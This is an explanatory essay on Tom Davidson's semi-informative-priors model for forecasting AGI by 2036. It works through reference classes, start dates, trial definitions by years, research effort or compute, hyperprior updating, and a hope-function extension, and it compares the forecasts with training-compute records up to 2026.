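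The data don't determine that divisor, because he did not count the failures. He argues that the bias is smaller than it looks, since a field that made no progress would not attract sustained effort for long, and a year without such effort does not count as a trial. This argument helps somewhat, but people can keep working in a failing field for a long time, as alchemists did for centuries.

The list has other weaknesses. Four of the ten entries measure how long a technology took to spread after somebody had built it. The first commercial steam engine dates from 1712, but Davidson ends the count in 1860, when steam supplied 80% of American power. He treats solar panels, electrification and the path from the first digital computer to the internet in the same way. For AGI, the count ends when the first system exists at an affordable cost. Using the earliest end date he gives for each, the other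 six entries average about 56 years, which would support a higher first-trial probability. On the other hand, few of the successes were explicit goals at the date from which he counts. In 1895, for example, nobody could have been aiming for a theory of particles that were still undiscovered. Davidson suggests that a goal set in advance may be less likely to succeed than open-ended exploration.

### Three weaker reference classes

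Davidson checks his estimate for AGI against the other technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. If a serious attempt is enough to give AGI a certain chance per year, it should give other ambitious technologies a similar chance, and the expected number of successes should be plausible. He supposes that fields are trying to build ten transformative technologies and that, on average, fewer than half a technology will arrive in ten years. This implies at most half a success in a hundred years of total effort, or a present chance of at most about 1/200 per technology per year. The chance on the first trial may have been higher, because earlier failures will have lowered it, so Davidson sets his upper limit at 1/100. If he expects fewer than a quarter of a technology, the limit is 1/300. He considers this reference class highly relevant in principle, but he gives the precise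 numbers very little weight because the test is hard to do cleanly.

Davidson's limit of 1/130 comes from how often technology has transformed work and society. AGI is only one development that could do so, so its chance in any year must be lower than the chance of some such development. Davidson assumes that history contains two of them, and that the chance of another in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Without the second assumption, two events in ten thousand years would give a chance of 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure is much higher for modern years only because they contain much more progress. Davidson finds this reference class somewhat informative because it quantifies the common objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic, but he admits that very few past developments, and possibly none, had a comparable impact.

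AI Impacts, a research group, examined how long notable mathematical conjectures take to resolve, using a set that nobody had explicitly selected for difficulty. An open conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Davidson trusts these data more than any of the others, but he gives the result the least weight because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

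The table shows the forecast that follows from each value, with one virtual success and a count that begins in 1956.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of serious scientific fields | above 1/3000; 1/300 conservative; 1/50 optimistic | above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most informative |
| Technologies that fields were seeking in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 | below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly informative |
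| Transformative technologies | below 1/130 | below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

Davidson combines these by judgement. He gives a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, prefers the upper part of it, and picks 1/300, "perhaps higher", when he has to name one number. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says he used these classes because he could extract a number from them, not because they were the most relevant. He also thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. Varying 1/300 by a factor of three in either direction gives forecasts from 1.6% to 8.9%.

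### How the forecast responds

With one virtual success and 64 failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 reduces to

16/(N + 79)

Across Davidson's preferred range of first-trial probabilities, the forecast is 1.5% at 1/1000, 4.2% at 1/300 and 8.9% at 1/100. Doubling the first-trial probability nearly doubles the forecast when *N* is much larger than 79. For example, moving from 1/1000 to 1/500 raises it from 1.5% to 2.8%. Doubling has less effect when *N* is close to 79 or smaller, so moving from 1/100 to 1/50 raises the forecast only from 8.9% to 12%.

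The failures keep the forecast below about 20%, but they set no lower limit on it. Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. In his framework, anyone whose forecast is well below 5% must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Moving the start date

If the count starts at some other date and reaches *n* failures by the end of 2020, the forecast becomes 16/(*N* + *n* + 15). The start date affects the forecast only through *n*, so it makes little difference when *n* is much smaller than *N*.

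Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she began with a 1/2 chance of rain on any day, her estimate is now 1/12. If she began with 1/50, it has fallen only to 1/60, because someone who thinks rain is rare learns little from ten dry days. From this lower starting point, her estimate would also change little if the true count were eight days or twelve. Likewise, a forecaster who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure, so her forecast depends little on when those decades began.

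There is a case for several start dates besides 1956. On one estimate, the computing power of a human brain had become affordable by about 2000. Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols around 1650. Someone could even argue for 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work and AGI would complete that automation. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for each start date.

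| First-trial probability | 2000 | 1956 | 1650 | 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/1000, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 makes no visible difference. At 1/300 it adds about half a percentage point, and at 1/50 almost seven. A start in 1945, the year of the first digital computer, gives nearly the same results as 1956 throughout. A start in 5000 BC gives about 0.2% in every row, because 7,020 failures outweigh any of these starting beliefs.

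Davidson rejects the last column as it stands because it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same chance of producing AGI as a year in the twenty-first century, although technology now advances much faster. He therefore tries three ways of giving early years less weight. The first weights each year by world population, on the assumption that twice as many people should make twice as much progress. The second uses the percentage growth of the world economy. The third uses the growth of French output per person, because France has long records and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. He scales each set of weights so that an average year between 1956 and 2020 still counts as one trial.

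| How early years count | Trials before 1956 | AGI by 2036, starting at 1/2 | Starting at 1/100 | Starting at 1/300 | Starting at 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By world population | 168 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| By world economic growth | 220 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| By French growth per person | 139 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Not at all | 0 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

Almost seven thousand calendar years become between 139 and 220 trials, and the forecast is between 1% and 7% whatever the first-trial probability. Even Laplace's value of one half gives only 5% to 7%. Davidson considers the third measure the most relevant but also the hardest to estimate for ancient times. The choice of measure matters little because all three give similar forecasts.

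Earlier failures have the same effect as a larger *N*, so a first-trial chance of 1/300 in 5000 BC, with trials weighted by population, is equivalent to a first-trial chance of 1/468 in 1956. After allowing for late and early starts, and for fewer virtual successes, Davidson widens his range for the probability of AGI by 2036 from 1.5–9% to 1–10%. He leaves his central estimate for yearly trials at about 4%.

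### Whether the reference class decides the answer

If the number of virtual successes and the start date make so little difference, the forecast depends mostly on 1/*N*, and therefore on which projects the forecaster compares with AGI. The academics who reviewed Davidson's report suggested several other reference classes, including hard business problems, the time between a technology's inception and its realisation, and extremely difficult ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon.

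The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 depends heavily on the reference class used to set the first-trial probability. Of the six ancient ambitions, only flight to the moon has been achieved. As a rough calculation, if people pursued each for 2,000 years, that is one success in 12,000 years of trying. A first-trial probability of 1/12,000 gives AGI a 0.1% chance by 2036, while Davidson's optimistic estimate from scientific fields gives 12%.

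Davidson concedes most of the objection. He says that his numbers rest on subjective choices about which classes to use, how to read vague words such as "ambitious" and "serious", and how much weight to give each class. In his defence, he says he tried to include both classes that raise the estimate and classes that lower it. Robin Hanson, one of the reviewers, begins his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by remarking that an ideal mathematical paper states its assumptions at the start, whereas in others readers must dig for them. Davidson does list his inputs at the start, but the detailed reasoning behind the most important one is in four separate supplements, so readers have to look beyond the main report to judge how well he balanced the classes.

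He also considers whether his framework would give too high a chance to finding the philosopher's stone or to the arrival of the Messiah, and argues that the inputs for such events would be different. No serious scientific field is working toward them, so the first-trial probability should be lower. People have hoped for some of them for a very long time, so the count of trials should start earlier. The initial probability that they are impossible should also be higher than for AGI, which most experts think is feasible, and the human brain proves that general intelligence can exist.

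This is a good reason to prefer scientific fields to ancient ambitions, but the forecaster who went away in 1956 could have known only part of it. She could have known about the brain, but not about the surveys of 2017 and 2020 that Davidson cites for expert opinion, or about the companies now trying to build AGI. She does learn from her yearly bulletins that the number of researchers kept growing, which is some evidence that the field was not hopeless. If she also relies on the surveys, she is using knowledge from after 1956 to set a belief she is supposed to have held before the first trial.

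The classes are also too coarse to distinguish AGI from nearby goals. Davidson accepts that his judgements might not change if the definition became slightly easier or harder to meet, although the true difficulty would. A large change of definition would alter the inputs, but by how much would still be a matter of judgement. For example, a program that plays chess like a grandmaster is a much easier goal and would not belong among the transformative technologies.

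A reader who commented on Epoch AI's guide went further, calling the approach useless and saying that a "first trial" is too poorly defined to have a sensible probability. But a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within a century, and a forecaster can argue about that chance directly, without studying what researchers could have done in the first year. The commenter also objected that the chance of success on the first trial need not have anything to do with the chance on later ones. This is an objection to exchangeability, and no choice of reference class can answer it.

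## Counting trials in years, research effort or computing power

Changing what counts as a trial can answer part of that objection. In the model, every trial has the same chance of success, but trials can differ in length. Someone who thinks AGI was more likely in 2015 than in 1960 can keep the chance per trial the same and count more trials in 2015.

The definition of a trial determines how many trials occur in a given period. With calendar years as trials, *N* = 300 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the 16 trials from 2021 to 2036 is 4.2%. If another definition put 32 trials in those years, with the same 64 failures before them, the chance would be 32/(363 + 32), or 8.1%.

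Davidson defines a trial in one of three ways: a calendar year, a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI so far, or a 1% rise in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single AI system. A researcher-year is a year's work by one person.

### From a growth equation to a 1% rise

Davidson takes the researcher-year clock from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

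dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a positive constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new research. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is above zero, while new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out if φ is below zero.

Davidson assumes that φ is less than 1. Dividing both sides by *A* shows why:

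growth rate of A = δL × A^(φ − 1)

If φ were 1, the growth rate would rise in step with the number of researchers. In the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. The equation fits that record only if *A*^(φ − 1) shrinks as *A* grows, which requires φ to be less than 1.

The next step is to express *A* in terms of *R*, the total researcher-years so far. Dividing the original equation by *A*^φ and adding up both sides over time gives

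A^(1 − φ)/(1 − φ) = δR

and therefore

A = kR^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ) and k is a constant

A 1% rise in *R* multiplies *A* by 1.01^*m*, whatever the size of *R*. If φ = 0.5, for example, then *m* = 2 and each 1% rise in total research raises the level of technology by 2.01%.

Davidson then assumes that every 1% rise in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Since each 1% rise in *R* always produces the same percentage rise in *A*, it also has a constant chance of producing AGI and can serve as a trial. The growth equation links *R* to *A* but doesn't justify the assumption about *A*, for which Davidson gives two reasons. He is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI needs, and successive 1% improvements seem to bring similar amounts of qualitative progress. Someone who thinks the last few steps to AGI will count for more than the earlier ones has no reason to accept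 the assumption.

If each trial is a 1% increase in total research, a field with 1,000 researcher-years behind it completes a trial with 10 more, while a field with 100,000 behind it needs 1,000 more. When total research grows at a steady 11% a year, every year contains about 10.5 trials, so a year of work by the handful of researchers in 1960 counts as much as a year of work by the thousands in 2015. As long as growth is steady, this method is equivalent to counting a fixed number of trials per calendar year, with the number set by the growth rate.

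Growth cannot stay steady forever, because AI researchers would eventually outnumber everyone else. Once their number levels off, each trial takes longer than the one before. Davidson considers a case where the number of researchers grows at 4.3% a year until about 2100 and then stays level. In that case, the chance that AGI has not arrived after 1.2 million years of effort is 41%. If calendar years are used as trials instead, the chance is about 0.02%.

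### Why a single researcher-year is a bad trial

Davidson rejects counting every researcher-year as one trial because, in a growing field, this keeps the yearly chance of success high however many years of failure have passed.

Suppose total research grows by a fraction *g* each year. After *R* failed researcher-years, the coming year adds *gR* more trials. With one virtual success, the chance that they all fail is

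(N − 1 + R)/(N − 1 + R + gR)

When *R* is much larger than *N*, the chance of another year without success approaches 1/(1 + *g*), so the yearly chance of success approaches *g*/(1 + *g*). At 11% growth that is about 10% a year, and it would still be about 10% after a thousand or a million years of exponentially growing effort without success. If the trials were calendar years and *N* = 300, the yearly chance would fall to 1/1,300 after a thousand failures.

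The hazard per trial falls, as it must in any model of this kind, but the number of trials per year rises just as fast, so the hazard per year stays constant.

Defining a trial as a single researcher-year also gives odd results early on. The yearly chance of AGI starts very low and climbs until total research is comparable with *N*, which concentrates the forecast around one period. The forecast might make AGI much more likely to arrive after 50 years than after 30 or 70, and Davidson thinks someone deeply unsure how hard the problem is has no grounds for such a claim.

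The growth equation offers this definition little support. With φ exactly equal to 1, each researcher-year would raise *A* by a fixed percentage, but Davidson knows of no evidence for that value. He says a forecaster could instead give every absolute increase in *A* the same chance of success. (That works only if φ is exactly zero, because a researcher-year adds δ*A*^φ to the level of technology.)

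He also tried a compromise in which the number of trials in a year depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. This gives plausible curves but has no simple connection to the growth equation. A further weakness of all these definitions is that they treat researchers only as an input. If people are entering AI in large numbers because earlier work succeeded, their arrival is also evidence of progress, which none of the definitions counts.

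### Carrying the first-trial probability to the researcher clock

A first-trial probability of 1/300 per year has to be converted before it can be applied to trials defined as 1% increases in research. Davidson asked how fast research would have to grow for the yearly forecast to seem right, then set the new first-trial probability so that both ways of counting trials give the same forecast at that growth rate. He could instead have looked up how many researcher-years earlier breakthroughs took.

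He sets this expected growth at 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, each year contains 4.23 trials. The yearly model has 299 virtual failures, so the equivalent number for the researcher model is 299 × 4.23, or about 1,265, which makes its first-trial probability about 1/1,266.

For actual growth, Davidson uses 11%, based on the rise in peer-reviewed AI papers over the two decades to 2019. Each year then holds 10.5 trials instead of 4.23, so a year of AI research counts for about two and a half ordinary years. There were about 671 failures from 1956 to 2020, and 168 more trials are due by the end of 2036. The chance that at least one succeeds is

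168/(1,265 + 671 + 168) ≈ 8%

which is roughly double the 4% from calendar years. It does not rise by the full factor of two and a half because faster growth also means more failures in the past. The table gives Davidson's forecasts for other growth rates, all with expected growth of 4.3%.

| Actual growth in research | Starting at 1/1000 per year | Starting at 1/300 | Starting at 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
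| 3% a year | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| 7% a year | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% |
| 11% a year | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% |
| 16% a year | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% |
| 21% a year | 5.3% | 11% | 16% |

If the field grows at the same rate before and after 2020, this method cannot give a probability of AGI by 2036 above 20%, however fast that growth is. The 16 years from 2020 to 2036 are a fifth of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036, and with steady growth they contain a fifth of the trials.

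Both growth rates are uncertain. For the expected rate, Davidson would have preferred to use the average for the fields whose successes gave him 1/300, but he used the rate for American research as a whole. Growth varies widely between fields, and an expected rate of 8.6%, near the top of the range in his source, lowers the forecast from 8% to 5.1%. He found no direct count of AI researchers over time from which to measure actual growth. Attendance at the largest conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, while one international series of AI publications grew by only 3% a year over its last decade. His range of 2% to 15% for forecasts that count trials by research effort reflects uncertainty about both growth and the first-trial probability.

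### The computing clock

Davidson's third way of counting trials is based on the hypothesis that larger training runs drive progress in AI. A trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a system, so trials occur only when a system uses more than the previous record. He would have preferred to count all the computing power used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast. The derivation is the same as for researchers, with the record amount of computing power in place of total researcher-years.

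To convert the first-trial probability, he estimates how many doublings of computing have the same effect as one doubling of research. He uses OpenAI's analysis of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Total research on AI roughly doubled in that time, if it grew at 11% a year. So one doubling of research had about the same effect as five doublings of computing.

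Davidson uses five as his central value. He admits that this stretches his own rules, because the isolated forecaster of 1956 could not have known about ImageNet. The value may also be too low, since the comparison leaves out some of what researchers contribute, such as new neural network designs. A higher exchange rate would make each rise in computing count for less and lower the forecast probability of AGI.

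At a ratio of five to one, the first-trial probability for a 1% rise in computing is about 1/6,300. The count of failed trials starts from the amount of computing that one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by a factor of a hundred billion, and OpenAI had spent around $4.6 million training its language model GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Together, the lower price and the larger budget amount to about 4,090 successive 1% rises, each counted as a failed trial.

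For the years to 2036, Davidson assumes that computing becomes another hundred times cheaper, and he considers two levels of spending. On the cautious path, the largest training run costs $100 million by 2036. This adds about 770 trials, so the chance of AGI is

770/(6,325 + 4,090 + 770) ≈ 7%

On the aggressive path, the largest run costs $100 billion, which adds about 1,470 trials and gives a 12% to 13% chance of AGI. (The heading of Davidson's table for this path reads $100 million by mistake.) The forecasts depend heavily on how much a doubling of computing is worth relative to a doubling of research. The two forecasts would be 13% and 22% if the doublings were worth the same, and 4.4% and 8.1% if a doubling of research were worth ten times as much.

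### Brains and evolution

Davidson also sets the first-trial probability without using the yearly figure. His colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would match what a human brain does. At that rate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years, and one version of the model gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses that many. With trials still counted from 1956, this "lifetime anchor" gives AGI an 8.9% chance of arriving by 2036 on the cautious path and a 16% chance on the aggressive one.

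Another version, the "evolutionary anchor", assumes an even chance that AGI arrives by the time 10⁴¹ operations have been used. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the nervous systems of all the animals in human ancestry performed this much computation. The count starts much later in this version, at 10²¹ operations, enough to run a brain-sized system for the two weeks of testing that Davidson supposes any AGI would need. The results are 13% and 22%.

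The evolutionary anchor gives a higher forecast than the lifetime anchor, despite its far more distant target, because it starts counting trials later. GPT-3 had used only about 300 times the computing at which the evolutionary anchor begins, so few failures count against that anchor. The lifetime anchor begins with a dollar's worth of computing in 1956 and gave AGI about an even chance of arriving by 2020, so AGI's failure to arrive by then lowers its forecast substantially.

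Davidson does not literally believe any of these biological hypotheses, and he says they depart from the spirit of his project. He averages them with the version based on the exchange rate and with one that spreads probability evenly over orders of magnitude of computing power. The result is 11% on the cautious path, 20% on the aggressive one, and 15% overall.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
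|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the largest amount of computing | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The number of virtual successes and the start date matter more when trials accumulate faster, because the failures up to 2020 were then less likely and so change the estimate more. The high estimate for researchers is 15%, but it falls to 9% with half a virtual success and rises to 25% with a start date of 2000. Davidson gives both changes about equal weight and treats them as roughly cancelling out, though he lowers the central estimate for computing power to 13%.

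### The computing clock since 2020

The growth of the largest training runs is among the easiest forecast inputs to compare with what happened. Davidson does not state his cautious path in operations, but it assumes that computing becomes 100 times cheaper and that the budget rises from $4.6 million to $100 million. Together, these changes would allow about 2,200 times the computation used to train GPT-3, which implies a record of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2036.

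The record was close to that by 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The increase in computing power from GPT-3 to Grok 4 amounts to about 746 trials, out of the roughly 770 that the cautious path spread over sixteen years. Davidson had called this path conservative because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, but he still gave it slightly more weight than the aggressive one.

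Later figures are less reliable. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but developers seldom publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders have to infer it from remarks about cost or from the size of data centres. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's largest model of early 2025, Epoch AI gives an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ that it labels speculative, with a plausible range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The top of that range is four times the bottom, a difference of only about 140 trials when trials are counted in computing power.

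The newest estimate is an informal one from *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, which gives about 10²⁷ operations as reasonable for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The calculation assumes that chips drawing 300 megawatts, enough power for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100s, run for three months at 40% of their capacity. That comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format. Neither company has confirmed the estimate.

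The only figure available for the computing power used to train GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a number of chips. The head of Nvidia put it at 100,000, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), but the number of operations can't be calculated without the type of chip and the length of the run. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* is a forecasting question about whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. The answer will be based on developers' statements or, if there are none, on Epoch AI's estimates.

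If the informal estimate is right, the record passed Davidson's cautious figure for 2036 ten years early. Measured in computing power, the trials he had spread over sixteen years took place in about six. Assuming that no system yet meets his definition of AGI, those trials count as failures, but they lower the hazard by only about 7%. The forecast for 2036 now depends mainly on how many more trials there will be, and on the cautious path there will be no more before that date.

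The table continues the calculation from 10²⁷ operations in 2026, with the five-to-one exchange rate and one virtual success.

| Growth of the largest run, 2026 to 2036 | Largest run in 2036 | Further trials | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁷ | 0 | 0% |
| Up to Davidson's aggressive figure | 6.5 × 10²⁹ | about 650 | 5.5% |
| Twofold a year | 10³⁰ | about 700 | 5.8% |
| Fivefold a year | 10³⁴ | about 1,620 | 13% |

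Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, the record for a single training run would reach even Davidson's aggressive figure in about 2030.

Growth seems unlikely to continue at that rate for ten more years. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, according to Epoch AI. It expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with more chips. One company can also buy only so much of the world's computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using around 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI bought all the rest, its share could grow no more than about tenfold. After that, its computing could grow only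 as fast as the world's supply.

A count that rises only when a training run sets a new record for computing power can also stop while progress continues. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of training runs partly to a shortage of chips and partly to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn computing into performance. In Davidson's computing-based count, those methods add no trials unless somebody also runs a larger training job. Counting by research effort has the opposite fault, because larger machines add no trials. Davidson suggests that a future version could define a trial by research and computing together, but he did not build one.

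### Weights on rival versions

A forecaster who finds several versions of the model plausible can take a weighted average of their forecasts. With equal weights on the three ways of counting trials, the central forecasts of 4%, 8% and 13% average about 8%. But weights chosen for 1956 need to be updated, because the failures up to 2020 were much more likely under some versions than under others.

A hyperprior is a set of weights on different versions of the model. The forecaster updates it by multiplying each weight by the probability of the observed failures under that version, then rescaling the weights to add up to one. For example, a forecaster who counts calendar years as trials might start with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000.

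| First-trial probability | Weight in 1956 | Chance it gave to 64 failures | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33% | 12% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 33% | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

With equal weights, the average of the last column is 9.5%. With the updated weights it is

0.074 × 18% + 0.36 × 8.9% + 0.56 × 1.5% ≈ 5.4%

The version that starts at 1/10 has the highest forecast and loses the most weight. Each version had already lowered its own forecast in response to the failures, so the fall from 9.5% to 5.4% comes entirely from the shift in weight between versions.

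Davidson at first thought this step was optional and that fixed weights might even be better. An example with a red button changed his mind. Someone gives equal weight to two theories, one that each press of the button has a 50% chance of making a sound and the other that the button never makes one. If he never changes the weights, he gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, so the chance that three presses are all silent is 0.75³, or 42%. Yet he also believes there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of three silences must be at least 50%. A bookmaker could exploit this contradiction. If he updates the weights after each silent press, the chance of three silences comes to 56%, and the contradiction disappears.

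Updating matters most when the versions assign very different probabilities to the past failures. In one of Davidson's tests, a forecaster gives equal weight to calendar years and to a fast computing clock, with a one-to-one exchange rate and the aggressive path. Updating lowers the weight on the computing clock from 50% to 23%, and the forecast from 13% to 8.3%. Versions with a late start lose very little weight, because they count few failed trials. A forecaster who combines a high first-trial probability with a recent start can therefore keep a high forecast despite the decades of failure.

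Averaging over first-trial probabilities also makes the combined forecast respond more to failed trials than any single version does. It in effect spreads the forecaster's belief about *p* more widely, as using fewer virtual successes would. Davidson found that adding about 0.2 virtual successes would offset this.

### If AGI is impossible

The hyperprior can include the claim that AGI is impossible as another version, with a forecast of zero for every year. This version gives each failure a probability of 100%, so its weight rises with every failure. The size of the increase depends on the other versions' forecasts. The table extends the earlier example to other first-trial probabilities. Impossibility starts with a weight of 20%, and a single version that uses calendar years has the remaining 80%.

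| First-trial probability of the rival | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | AGI by 2036, no weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

Past a certain point, greater optimism in 1956 leads to a lower forecast in 2020. A forecaster who started at 1/10 thought that AGI, if possible, would probably come within a decade, so after 64 years of failure she concludes that it is probably impossible. One who started at 1/300 did not expect it that soon, so the same failures make her only slightly more inclined to think it impossible.

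Davidson finds the large shifts implausible and takes them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20. In his final estimate, he gives impossibility an initial weight of 10%. He raised that weight slightly to cover the view that AGI needs so many separate achievements that a hundred years of effort would have almost no chance of success.

### Davidson's overall estimate

Davidson's central estimate combines all of these pieces. He also gives a lower estimate that uses cautious values for nearly every input, and a higher one that uses aggressive values.

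| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Cost of the largest run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
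| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He acknowledges that he chose the weights by intuition. Half of the central weight on computing, or 15% of the total, goes to the evolutionary anchor. Because that version starts late, it loses little weight to past failures and has the highest forecast in the mixture. Recalculating the central estimate from his inputs shows that it supplies about two fifths of the final 8%. Without it, the forecast would be between 5% and 6%.

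Davidson regards 1% and 18% as reasonable bounds on the probability of AGI by 2036. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%, little more than the 18% that counting trials only in calendar years would give. Counting them in research effort or computing power adds most of the extra probability before 2036, because he assumes that growth in the number of researchers then slows to about 4% a year and that spending on the largest training runs stops rising.

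## Why a search of unknown length gives a similar forecast

The trial model treats years of AI research like coin tosses, so a failed year doesn't make success more likely the next year. But researchers can also learn what not to try again. Suppose AGI is one of *M* candidate designs, which researchers test one at a time. Each failure removes a candidate, so the next test is more likely to succeed than the last.

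### Crossing candidates off a list

If the candidates are in random order and nobody tests one twice, the hazard after *n* failures is

1/(M − n)

With 300 candidates and one test a year, the hazard is 1/300 in the first year and 1/236 after the 64 failures up to 2020. After 299 failures, the last candidate is certain to succeed. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/236, or 6.8%, compared with 4.2% in the trial model that also starts at 1/300.

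The two models differ in whether researchers remember their failures. If researchers forgot them and drew from the full list every year, they would be running i.i.d. trials, each with the same chance of success, *p* = 1/*M*.

The list is a longer version of the five boxes with one prize. Its results are exchangeable because AGI is equally likely to be at any position. But the series is finite, so the proof that the hazard never rises does not apply.

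Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out how the chances change during a search when the searcher is unsure that there is anything to find. In their example, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is there, each drawer is equally likely. Before the search, the chance that it is in the first drawer is 10%. After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. The two chances are now equal because only one drawer is left.

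If *c* is the initial chance that the object is in one of the *M* places, their formulas after *n* failures are

chance that it is there at all = c(M − n)/(M − cn)

chance that it is in the next place = c/(M − cn)

With a list of 300 candidates and Davidson's initial weight of 10% on AGI being impossible, the failures up to 2020 lower the chance that AGI is possible from 90% to 88% but raise the hazard from 1/333 to 1/269. A forecaster can therefore become less confident that AGI will ever arrive while assigning a higher probability to its arrival in the next year.

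In *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, an online discussion from about 2011, someone asked whether, after some point, each further year without a takeoff (a sudden leap in AI's abilities) should lower the estimated chance of one in the coming decade. A commenter answered that this resembled a search for something that might not exist, and pointed to the hope function. The chance for the next decade keeps rising while candidates remain if the length of the list is known, but eventually starts to fall if the length is unknown.

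### When nobody knows the length

Let *M* be the length of the list in years, and suppose the forecaster knows only that it is at least *m*. She gives longer lists less weight, with a density proportional to *M*^(−1 − *a*). The chance that the list is longer than *x* years is then (*m*/*x*)^*a*. With *a* = 1, doubling *x* halves this chance. A smaller *a* puts more weight on very long lists.

The following calculation is not Davidson's. It treats time as continuous. For a list of known length *M*, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point, so the probability per year is 1/*M* up to year *M* and zero afterwards. Averaging over all lists long enough to reach year *t* gives

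probability per year at t = ∫ (1/M) × a m^a/M^(1 + a) dM

where the integral runs from *m* or *t*, whichever is larger, to infinity. The result is

before year m: a/[(a + 1)m]

after year m: a m^a/[(a + 1)t^(1 + a)]

Adding up the probability that lies beyond year *t* gives the survival probability:

before year m: [(a + 1)m − at]/[(a + 1)m]

after year m: m^a/[(a + 1)t^a]

The hazard is the first quantity divided by the second:

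before year m: a/[(a + 1)m − at]

after year m: a/t

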